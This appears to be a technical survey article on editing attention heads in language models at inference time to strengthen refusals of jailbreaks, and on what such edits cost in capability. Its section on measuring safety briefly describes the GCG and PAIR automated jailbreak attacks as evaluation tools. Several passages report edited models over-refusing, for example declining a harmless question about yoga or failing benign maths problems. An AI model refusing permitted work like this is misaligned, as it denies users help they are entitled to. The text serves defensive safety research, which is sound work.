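# Editing attention heads at inference time to strengthen refusals, and what it costs in capability

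## Attention heads, refusals and the settings of an edit

Attention-head editing changes how a language model behaves by altering the output of some of its attention heads, the small parallel units that carry information from one part of a text to another. One use is to make chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Researchers pick a set of heads, usually a small minority of those in the model, and strengthen or weaken each head's output or push it towards refusal. The model needs no retraining.

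Editing attention heads to strengthen refusals is a response to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Further training can close some of the gaps, but as Obidov, Yu and colleagues point out in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), it is expensive and can weaken abilities the model already had. Editing a few heads is much cheaper, but heads that help with refusing may help with other things too. Editing too many heads, or changing them too much, can damage ordinary performance and even refusal itself.

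### Inside a transformer layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. For every token, the model keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers exchange information.

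A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a request can pick up something from a word near the beginning. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

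Both steps are additions, so the stream at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention parts and MLPs have added so far. Each part actually works on a normalised copy of the stream, which the formulas leave out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, explains that people usually omit this detail because, for any given input, normalisation is close to a simple rescaling, so the stream can still be treated as a sum.

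The attention part consists of heads that run side by side. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, using weight matrices of its own. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

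where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's vectors. The head output $z$ at a position is the average of the values, weighted by $A$. So the weights settle where the head gets its information from, and the values settle what it passes on.

A head output is short. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 numbers as common lengths, while the stream in a large model can have tens of thousands. A matrix called the output projection, $W_O$, converts between the two. The usual textbook account lays the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the result by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as cutting the matrix into blocks, one for each head, and adding up the products:

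$$\mathrm{Attn} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, z_h .$$

Head editing is possible because each of the $H$ heads in the layer has its own term in this equation, so an edit can change one term without changing the others in that layer. The edit does affect every later layer, because they all receive the altered residual stream, and their response need not be proportional to the change.

### Where refusals come from

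A chat model first learns to predict text, then to behave like an assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a typical sequence. The team pre-trained its models on about 15 trillion tokens, then tuned them on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. It added the safety measures during this later stage. A chat model therefore learns to refuse mostly late in training, from a comparatively small amount of data.

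What does that training leave behind? Part of the answer is the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activations when it refuses and when it complies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, averaged each group and subtracted:

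$$r = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{harmless}).$$

These models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the two groups served as stand-ins for refusing and complying. Each layer and token position gave a candidate vector, and the team kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. Adding this vector to the stream made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction weakened refusals.

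Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) refine this method in *From Detection to Refusal*. They pair prompts that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other, and record the residual stream while the model answers each one. Their direction is the average difference between the recordings for the refusal and the helpful reply, which fits the definition more literally than comparing the requests does.

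The name "refusal direction" may not describe exactly what the vector represents. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post the same team published shortly before the 2024 paper, says the vector might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something no person could put into words. Barez and colleagues add that finding one direction that steers refusal does not rule out others. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025 that suggest there are others: Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a jailbroken model may still register a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

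*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks some ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. A single direction may therefore be useful for controlling refusal even if it doesn't fully describe it. The shared trade-off also suggests that choosing a different direction will not, by itself, keep the model from refusing harmless requests.

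### Four ways to change a head

A head can be edited in four ways. Adding a vector replaces the head output $z$ with $z + v$, where $v$ points towards the desired behaviour. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used this to make a model's answers more truthful. Switching a head off sets $z$ to zero, so the head contributes nothing. Redirecting attention changes the attention weights $A$, so the head draws information from different tokens. Multiplying replaces $z$ with $\alpha z$, which amplifies the head if $\alpha$ is above 1 and weakens it if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

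It might seem that any such edit needs extra code that steps in each time the model produces a token. For a constant multiplier, one line of algebra removes the need:

$$W_O^{h}(\alpha z_h) = (\alpha W_O^{h})\, z_h .$$

Multiplying a head's output by a factor $\alpha$ is equivalent to multiplying every number in its block of the output projection by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ switches the head off. Chu and colleagues scale the blocks of the chosen heads once and save the result as an ordinary model file, so the edited model runs at the same speed as the original. A separate fixed factor for each number in the head output can also be folded into the weights, because it only rescales the individual columns of the block. Obidov and colleagues note that, unlike a single factor for the whole head, these separate factors can change the direction of the head's contribution as well as its size.

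Addition works out almost as neatly:

$$W_O^{h}(z_h + v_h) = W_O^{h} z_h + W_O^{h} v_h .$$

The last term does not depend on the input at all. It is a constant, and adding a constant to the output of a layer is what engineers call a bias. Li and colleagues use $v_h = \alpha\sigma_h\theta_h$, where $\theta_h$ is the chosen direction for that head, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. However many heads they edit in a layer, the constants add up to one vector,

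$$b_\ell = \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\,(\alpha\sigma_h\theta_h),$$

which they can store in the weights as the bias of the output projection. They released an edited version of LLaMA-2-7B made in this way.

Both identities hold only if the edit is the same for every prompt and at every token. The method of Obidov and colleagues deliberately doesn't meet this condition. It computes a new multiplier from the head's query at each token of the prompt, so a small controller has to run alongside the model. Redirected attention can't be folded into the weights either, because which tokens should get more weight depends on the prompt. Fixed edits, though, don't have to be applied at inference time. An experimenter can try out a multiplier while the model runs, then write the chosen value into the weights without changing what the edited model computes.

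### Share and strength

Every edit of this sort has two main settings. The edited share is the percentage of the model's attention heads that the edit changes. The edit strength is how much it changes each head, given as a multiplier on the head's output or as the size of an added vector.

The percentages of heads edited represent only a small number of heads. Llama-3-8B, which appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same layout for LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, and also gives the layers and heads of the other models below.

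| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All heads | 1% | 3% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 10 | 31 | 51 | 205 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 × 16 | 448 | 4 | 13 | 22 | 90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 16 | 48 | 80 | 320 |
| LLaMA-65B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 51 | 154 | 256 | 1,024 |

Some studies rank the heads on two separate scores and edit the top few percent of each list. If they take 3 percent from each and the selections do not overlap, the edit changes 6 percent of the heads. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses to save memory, can also complicate the count of edited heads. The 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3-8B share 8 sets of keys and values, four heads to a set. Each head still has its own queries, output and block of $W_O$, so edits to head outputs can treat all 32 separately, but an edit to one set of keys or values would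 affect four heads.

The strength of an edit is harder to compare across studies than the share of heads edited. Chu and colleagues mostly use a multiplier of 2, while Li and colleagues settled on adding 15 standard deviations to each of 48 heads in LLaMA-7B, about 4.7 percent of the total. We can't tell which edit is stronger by comparing 2 with 15, and the two edits also act differently. Multiplication changes a head's contribution by $(\alpha - 1)W_O^h z_h$, which is large when the head was already contributing a lot and small when it was contributing little. Adding a fixed vector makes the same change on every prompt, including harmless ones. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing the best strength or number of heads, so they searched by experiment, and most later work does something similar.

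### Measuring safety and its price

Researchers test whether an edit has helped by giving the model harmful requests, both plain and disguised as jailbreaks. Two automated attacks are often used. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses access to a model's internals to search for text that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to reword a request repeatedly based on the target's replies.

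The safety rate is the percentage of harmful prompts that get a response judged safe. The judge is usually another model. Chu and colleagues use Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to spot harmful content. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Obidov and colleagues report an attack rejection rate, which counts only the prompts that the model rejects. Their judge is WildGuard, and when they checked it against a human annotator, the two agreed on 525 of 540 responses.

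Refusal scores and safety scores can disagree. A model broken by an edit may answer a harmful request with gibberish, which a classifier could well label safe even though the model hasn't refused. Counting refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" can miss harmful text that follows the apology. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported both a refusal score and a safety score.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually one that looks harmful, such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?" That example comes from XSTest, a collection of such prompts that Obidov and colleagues use. Chu and colleagues draw theirs from a larger set, OR-Bench. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safety rate, so a safety rate means little without an over-refusal rate next to it. Obidov and colleagues also track a benign pass rate, the percentage of ordinary harmless prompts that get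 a helpful answer.

Capability benchmarks measure the rest of the cost. The most common is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects in the sciences, the humanities and elsewhere. Its questions have four options, so a score near 25 percent amounts to guessing, and a model that falls that far has lost whatever the exam was measuring. Perplexity tests something more basic, namely how well the model predicts ordinary text, such as the Wikipedia articles in a dataset called WikiText. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

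$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. It can reveal damage that an exam misses, because a model may still pick the right option out of four when its grip on running text has started to slip.

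## Why a wider or stronger edit should cost more, in theory

Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, which makes part of an edit's cost predictable on paper. Call the vector that head $i$ adds to the stream its write, $w_i = W_O^{i} z_i$. Multiplying $K$ heads by $\alpha$ keeps every original write and adds $\alpha - 1$ further copies of it, so the direct change to the stream is

$$\Delta = (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i .$$

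This leaves out how later layers react, which matters a good deal and comes in further down.

Each write has a part that lies along the refusal direction and a remainder at right angles to it. With $\hat r$ for the refusal direction scaled to length one,

$$w_i = s_i\,\hat r + u_i .$$

The number $s_i$ measures how strongly the head pushes towards refusal. The edit also amplifies the remainder $u_i$, which is everything else the head was adding. This might be information about grammar, the topic of the request, or something no one could name.

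The refusal parts all point the same way, so they add like ordinary numbers, and ten equal heads push ten times as hard as one. The total of the remainders depends on the angles between them. If each has length $u$ and the average cosine between pairs is $\rho$, then

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i \Big\rVert = u\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\rho}.$$

The total of the remainders grows as the square root of $K$ if they are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), because they partly cancel, and in proportion to $K$ if they all point the same way ($\rho = 1$). Even a little overlap matters when there are many heads, because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of $K$.

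Measured overlap between real heads ranges from about chance to far above it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads within one layer and finds that the parts of the stream they write to overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly more. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines heads that share the function of marking each token's position in the text, and finds that two of them overlap at 0.61, where chance would give 0.004. Safety heads also share a function, so some overlap seems likely, though part of it may lie along the refusal direction, where it helps. Neither paper measured the remainders of safety heads.

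### Diminishing returns from ranked heads

Researchers rank the heads and edit the best first. If they rank by refusal signal, each further head adds no more of it than the last, and usually less. The remainders don't necessarily shrink too, although they may if the score favours heads with large outputs. If all heads were equally good and their remainders unrelated, a wider edit would be better, because the refusal signal would grow faster than the disturbance.

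Each head's contribution to the edit has a refusal part and a remainder, which adds disturbance. If the remainders are equal in length and unrelated to each other, adding another head improves the ratio of refusal signal to disturbance only if its refusal part is more than about half the average of the heads already in the edit. If the remainders overlap completely, its refusal part has to be larger than that average, which is impossible when heads are added in order from the largest refusal part to the smallest.

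The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In this example, an edit doubles each head ($\alpha = 2$) and every remainder has length 1. Each head's refusal part is 0.5 for the first 10 heads, 0.3 for the next 21 and 0.05 for the next 20. The totals of 10, 31 and 51 heads correspond to 1, 3 and 5 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B.

| Heads doubled | Refusal signal | Disturbance, unrelated remainders | Disturbance, $\rho = 0.1$ | Disturbance, complete overlap |
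|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 31 | 11.3 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 31 |
| 51 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 17.5 | 51 |

Editing 51 heads instead of 31 adds 9 percent to the refusal signal, but it adds 28 percent to the disturbance if the remainders are unrelated and 57 percent if $\rho$ is 0.1. Of the three sizes, 31 heads gives the best ratio of signal to disturbance if the remainders are unrelated, but 10 heads gives the best ratio if $\rho$ is 0.1.

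### From disturbance to damage

A stronger edit reduces capability more because damage grows faster than disturbance. The ratios in the table don't explain this, since raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 would double every signal and disturbance and leave the ratios unchanged.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analysed edits that add a vector to the residual stream with a coefficient $c$. They scored behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, and helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. Under their assumptions,

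$$B(c) \ge \tanh(kc + \operatorname{artanh} B_0), \qquad P(c) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,a\,(1 + b c^2)},$$

where $B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values without the edit and $k$, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The first bound rises roughly linearly before it levels off. The second falls with the square of $c$, so a small edit can buy a lot of alignment for little loss.

The square comes from treating the edit as random noise on the scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose it raises one wrong answer's score by $x$ and lowers another's by $x$. The model uses an exponential to turn scores into probabilities, so the average weight of the two changes by a factor of $(e^{x} + e^{-x})/2$, or about $1 + x^2/2$. The wrong answers therefore gain weight overall, even though their average score stays the same.

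In tests on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to flip the sign of the behaviour score, while the probability of correct answers on MMLU fell only moderately. However, the formula for helpfulness gives only an upper bound. At $c = 0$ this bound is usually above the true value, so it can't prove that a weak edit reduces helpfulness.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, so a small step in any direction leaves the loss unchanged to first order but raises it to second order. They proved that in a simplified model, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rises with the square of the steering strength near zero. They then steered eleven real models and measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss followed the same U-shape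 around zero strength.

Both results concern added vectors. If amplified remainders behave in a similar way, the square combines with the sum over heads to give a rough rule:

$$\text{damage} \propto (\alpha-1)^2\,\big[K + K(K-1)\rho\big].$$

The rule applies to small edits, and it still ignores what the rest of the network does with the altered stream.

### Normalisation and compounding

Every layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a roughly fixed length. If an edit makes one part of the stream longer, normalisation makes everything else shorter. Suppose the edit adds a vector at right angles to the stream, with a length $\eta$ times the stream's own. After normalisation, whatever was there before has shrunk by a factor of

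$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}} .$$

The loss is half a percent at $\eta = 0.1$, 11 percent at 0.5, 29 percent at 1 and 55 percent at 2. The information the model needs for the rest of its work gets weaker, even if the edit never touched the heads that supplied it.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of the residual stream varies so much with depth and model family that one fixed strength can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Multipliers have the same problem, since doubling a head's output has much more effect where the stream is short relative to that output. This is a good reason to measure strength relative to the stream, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does by reporting a ratio like $\eta$ next to the raw coefficient.

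Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as an added vector's strength grows without limit, the vector outweighs everything else and the model's output stops depending on the prompt. Damage then levels off, because a stronger vector can't reduce the prompt's influence any further. Amplifying heads shouldn't make the output fully independent of the prompt, since the heads' own outputs still vary with it, but extreme amplification would leave the model with little information beyond what those heads carry.

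The effect of an edit can also compound across layers. An edit in an early layer changes the input of every later head, including heads that the edit also amplifies. If one doubled head feeds another and the second responds in proportion, the signal along that path quadruples. With $n$ such heads in a row, each scaled by $\alpha$, the factor is $\alpha^n$. Normalisation keeps real models from following this exactly, but the rest of each head's output can travel along the same paths as the refusal signal and be amplified with it.

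Chu and colleagues found such a path between detection heads, which attend to the harmful word in a request, and refusal heads, which push along the refusal direction during the answer. They ran pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and copied only the detection heads' outputs from one run into the other. In five of six models, copying the harmless outputs into the harmful run closed 20 to 35 percent of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and copying the harmful outputs into the harmless run closed 39 to 71 percent. In the sixth, Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.7 and 18 percent. A detection head can therefore strengthen refusal even if its own output has almost no component along the refusal direction, and the sum at the start of this section would leave out that benefit.

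### An edit that vanishes on harmless requests

Most of the capability loss would disappear if the edit did nothing on harmless requests. Amplifying a head partly achieves this, but only if the head produces little output on those requests, and there is no guarantee that it does.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, built the condition into the edit itself. AlphaSteer works on the residual stream in the middle layers rather than on single heads. It replaces the fixed refusal vector with one computed from the current activation $h$:

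$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde\Delta \hat P h .$$

The matrix $\hat P$ is computed from a matrix $H_b$ whose columns are the activations of a set of harmless prompts. Multiplying $h$ by $\hat P$ keeps only the part of $h$ in the null space of $H_b$, meaning the directions in which the harmless activations have no component, so $\hat P H_b = 0$. Regularised least squares then fits $\tilde\Delta$ so that $\tilde\Delta\hat P h$ is as close as possible to the refusal vector for a set of harmful prompts. At any strength $\lambda$, the edit should therefore give harmful prompts the full push toward refusal without changing the activations of harmless ones. It adds one matrix multiplication in each edited layer at inference time.

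Sheng and colleagues tested this on seven kinds of jailbreak. They measured utility as the average score on four tests: XSTest for over-refusal, AlpacaEval for following instructions, and two sets of math problems. Each cell below gives the percentage of jailbreaks rejected, followed by the utility score.

| Model | Unedited | Refusal vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 / 67 | 100 / 29 | 92 / 67 |
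| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 / 78 | 100 / 20 | 97 / 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 / 64 | 99 / 2 | 98 / 62 |

With the unconditional edit, shown in the middle column, Gemma went from solving 79 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems to solving none. A simple on-off switch can do as much damage. When the team ran CAST, an earlier method that adds the refusal vector only when an activation crosses a threshold, all three models scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems. The team examined Llama and found that most of those problems had fallen on the harmful side of the threshold.

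*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of such edits, states that AlphaSteer's push vanishes for harmless prompts whose activations lie in the span of the harmless training activations. A new kind of harmless request may fall outside that span, where the guarantee does not apply. With 3,000 harmless training prompts instead of about 14,000, Llama's utility score fell from 67 to 53, and the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 91 to 58 percent. Removing all mathematics from the training prompts did little damage, though, so the span can cover subjects that the prompts leave out.

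The zero is also approximate, because Llama's stream has 4,096 dimensions and 14,000 varied prompts will normally have some component in all of them, which leaves no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the 60 percent of directions with the smallest components as empty. Raising that percentage strengthens refusals but can reduce utility. At 10 percent, Llama rejected 82 percent of jailbreaks and kept all its utility, while at 99 percent it rejected 99 percent of jailbreaks and its utility fell to 42.

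The same algebra means that a jailbreak whose activation lies in the harmless span also gets no push, however large $\lambda$ is. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a worse trade-off between safety and MMLU for AlphaSteer than for its own method on three models, with the largest losses on Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison comes from a competing team, but it suggests that the near-zero capability loss in the table depends on the set-up.

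### Predictions for head edits

Without such a constraint, capability should fall as share and strength increase together, slowly at first and then faster. The rough rule also helps show how much the remainders overlap. To do the same damage as a multiplier of 2 on 10 heads, a multiplier of 1.5 should take 40 heads if the remainders are unrelated and about 20 if they overlap completely. Ranking and compounding will make those figures less exact, but a grid of shares and strengths, such as the one Chu and colleagues measured, can at least show whether a weaker edit can cover more heads for the same damage.

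Safety should rise and then fall, though the theories agree less about the fall. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of most individual words tied to the target behaviour rises, peaks and drops as a few words take over, while the behaviour as a whole keeps rising towards a ceiling. In their real models it sometimes dipped because punctuation crowded out the relevant words. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, allow for a true reversal. They write the log-odds of the target behaviour at strength $m$ as

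$$(a m + b)\,D(m) + c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants and $D(m)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the edit carries activations away from the region that training prepared the later layers to handle. While $D$ is close to 1 the behaviour strengthens in a straight line, and once $D$ drops the gain can collapse. The curve fits their data closely, but it has enough free parameters to fit many smooth bends, and none of their tasks involved refusing jailbreaks.

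One result from Chu and colleagues looks like the predicted fall. On Llama-3-8B, doubling the top detection and refusal heads gave a safety rate of 89 percent against ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a language model tuned to write jailbreaks. Amplifying a set of MLP neurons that push along the refusal direction raised safety on its own, but adding it to the head edit cut the rate to 27 percent. Safety on plain harmful requests also dropped, from 100 percent to 91. The other five models showed no such drop on plain requests, so the turning point probably differs from model to model. A safety rate can also fail to show the fall, because gibberish may count as safe.

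## How heads and layers are chosen

When an edit changes a few percent of a model's heads, its success depends on choosing the right ones, because changing a badly chosen head still disturbs the model. Most researchers score every head on a set of sample prompts and choose those with the highest scores. The usual scores measure where a head gets its information, what it adds to the residual stream, or how well a classifier can sort prompts by its output. These scores are all correlational, so a head can score highly without affecting whether the model refuses, and the ranking needs to be tested by experiment.

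### Attention to the harmful word

Chu and colleagues find their detection heads using 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word ("bomb" against "model"), the same kind of pairs they use to find their refusal direction. The two prompts in a pair have the same length, so their positions line up one to one.

The team runs the model on both prompts and records how much attention each head pays, from the last token of the prompt, to the word that differs. The last token matters because the model starts its answer from there, and it is the only position that can draw on the whole request. The detection score is the average difference:

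$$D_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(A_{\ell,h}^{\text{harm}}[-1,t]-A_{\ell,h}^{\text{neut}}[-1,t]\Big)\right].$$

Here $A[-1,t]$ is the attention weight from the last token to position $t$, $T$ is the set of positions where the prompts differ, and the average runs over all the pairs. If a head puts 30 percent of its attention on "bomb" and 5 percent on "model", the difference for that pair is 0.25. If it puts 30 percent on each, the difference is 0, so the subtraction screens out heads that attend to the object of the sentence whatever it is.

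A high score shows that the head reacts to the swap, but not why. "Bomb" is a more striking word than "model", and the head might respond to that instead of to the danger. The score also doesn't measure the value vectors, which determine what the head passes on, so a head could attend closely to "bomb" and send nothing about harm to later layers.

### Output along the refusal direction

The refusal heads come from the same pairs, but Chu and colleagues measure them while the model writes its answers. Each layer has its own refusal direction, $d_\ell$. The team averages each head's write over the tokens of a refusal and takes the inner product with that direction:

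$$c_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\langle \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} W_O^{\ell,h}\, z_{\ell,h,t}\,,\; d_\ell \right\rangle\right],$$

where $y$ is the refusal and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. This number, the refusal alignment, is the part of the head's write that lies along the refusal direction, multiplied by the length of $d_\ell$.

When heads from all layers are ranked together, heads score higher in layers where refusals and helpful replies lie farther apart. This distance doesn't affect how heads rank within a layer. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so the formula may favour late layers.

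The score also uses only the refusals, without subtracting what the head writes during helpful replies. A head that writes the same vector in every answer can therefore rank near the top if that vector happens to point in the right direction. Doubling such a head's output would push the model towards refusing everything. The recording is also made while the model is already refusing, so some of the top heads may help word the apology without having helped cause the refusal.

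A variant by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, avoids this last problem by measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. It uses one direction $r$ for the whole model, found by the method of Arditi and colleagues:

$$s_h = \frac{\lvert W_O^{h} z_h \cdot r\rvert}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of $r$ and using the same $r$ in every layer puts all layers on one scale. The drawback of taking the absolute value is that a head that pushes hard away from refusal scores as high as one that pushes equally hard towards it. Anyone who wanted to amplify the top heads would have to restore the sign first.

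Chu and colleagues tested how selective the heads selected with these scores are in three models. They measured how much the detection heads and the refusal heads contributed to the refusal direction at the last token of five kinds of prompt. Each cell gives the figure for detection heads, then the figure for refusal heads.

| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Guanaco-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
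| Harmless but looks harmful | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.006 / 0.117 | 0.010 / 0.084 | 0.019 / −0.054 |
| Hard exam questions | 0.014 / 0.119 | 0.009 / 0.096 | 0.033 / 0.066 |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |

The mathematics problems and exam questions produce the weakest signal in every model, so the heads aren't simply responding to difficulty. The detection heads are fairly selective, with a signal three to four times as strong on harmful prompts as on harmless ones that look harmful. The refusal heads are less selective, especially in Llama-2, where their signal on ordinary harmless requests is 63 percent of its level on harmful ones, compared with 33 percent in Guanaco and 27 percent in Qwen3. Doubling these heads in Llama-2 therefore also pushes the model considerably towards refusing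 ordinary harmless requests.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from a model's activations. Li and colleagues chose their 48 heads this way, by testing how well a probe on each head could tell true answers from false ones. For harmful requests, Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, record each head output $z_{\ell,h}$ at the last token of the prompt and train one logistic classifier per head on labelled examples:

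$$p_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\ell,h}^{\top} z_{\ell,h} + b_{\ell,h})}},$$

where $p_{\ell,h}$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful and training sets $w$ and $b$. They rank the heads by accuracy on separate validation prompts and keep the best 16. *AISA* doesn't edit these heads. It averages their 16 probabilities into a risk score and uses the score to shift the model's choice of words towards a refusal.

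Before settling on heads, the team trained probes at 15 places in every layer of an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B, which its makers had tuned to be as helpful as possible with no safety training. At most of these places, a simple probe matched or beat the published results of dedicated safety classifiers on the same benchmark. Probes on head outputs had the lowest average accuracy but also the highest peak accuracy. Heads therefore differ a great deal in how clearly they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is a reason to select heads.

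High probe accuracy is weaker evidence that the selected heads control refusal. The uncensored model refused or gave only slight help on a little over 45 percent of harmful requests and gave more help on the rest, even though the probe could read the relevant information from its heads. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a head whose output differs by a tiny but consistent amount can score 100 percent. And the probe reads the output before $W_O$ maps it into the residual stream, so it can't show whether any later layer uses the difference.

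A probe ranking can't separate the top heads when the classification is too easy. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that steer models through their activations, tested Li and colleagues' method on five simple instructions, such as answering in lowercase or in one sentence. The probes had to distinguish a question followed by the instruction from the same question without it. Probes on between 643 and 745 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly. The method edits only 48 heads, so the tie-breaking rule chose all of them.

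After the edits, the model complied with the five instructions 3.2 percent of the time on average, the same rate as before, while the best of the methods that add a vector to the residual stream reached 39.3 percent. One instruction was to end with a fixed sentence. Probes on 650 heads were perfectly accurate for this instruction, but the edited model never produced the sentence. Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up superficial cues that many heads would carry, such as the wording of the extra instruction.

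With so few examples, heads can also rank highly by luck. A probe that is right 95 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of classifying all 40 examples correctly, so with over a thousand heads to compare, many could reach the top by chance alone. Plain harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart too, so ranking heads for refusal could produce the same tie unless the validation prompts are harder.

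Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found that editing heads that have accurate probes can worsen a model's performance. To improve models at mathematics, they looked for heads whose output differed between problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. When they steered the heads with the most accurate probes, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of competition problems fell from 40.8 to 23.6 percent, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 53.8 to 30.6 percent.

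Their alternative scores each head by what a shift in its output would do to the model's first word:

$$s_{\ell,h} = \big(W_U^{\top}\Delta p\big)^{\top}\, W_O^{\ell,h}\,(\sigma_{\ell,h}\,\theta_{\ell,h}).$$

The term on the right is the planned edit, a shift of one standard deviation $\sigma$ along the head's direction $\theta$, after the output projection. On the left, $\Delta p$ is the difference between how often each token opens a correct answer and how often it opens an incorrect one, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. A head ranks highly if shifting it would favour the openings of correct answers. When heads were chosen this way, accuracy on grade-school problems rose by an average of 16 percentage points across three models.

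This kind of score should suit refusals, since they tend to open with a few stock phrases. However, the formula measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it would miss detection heads that strengthen refusal through later heads.

### Removing the chosen heads

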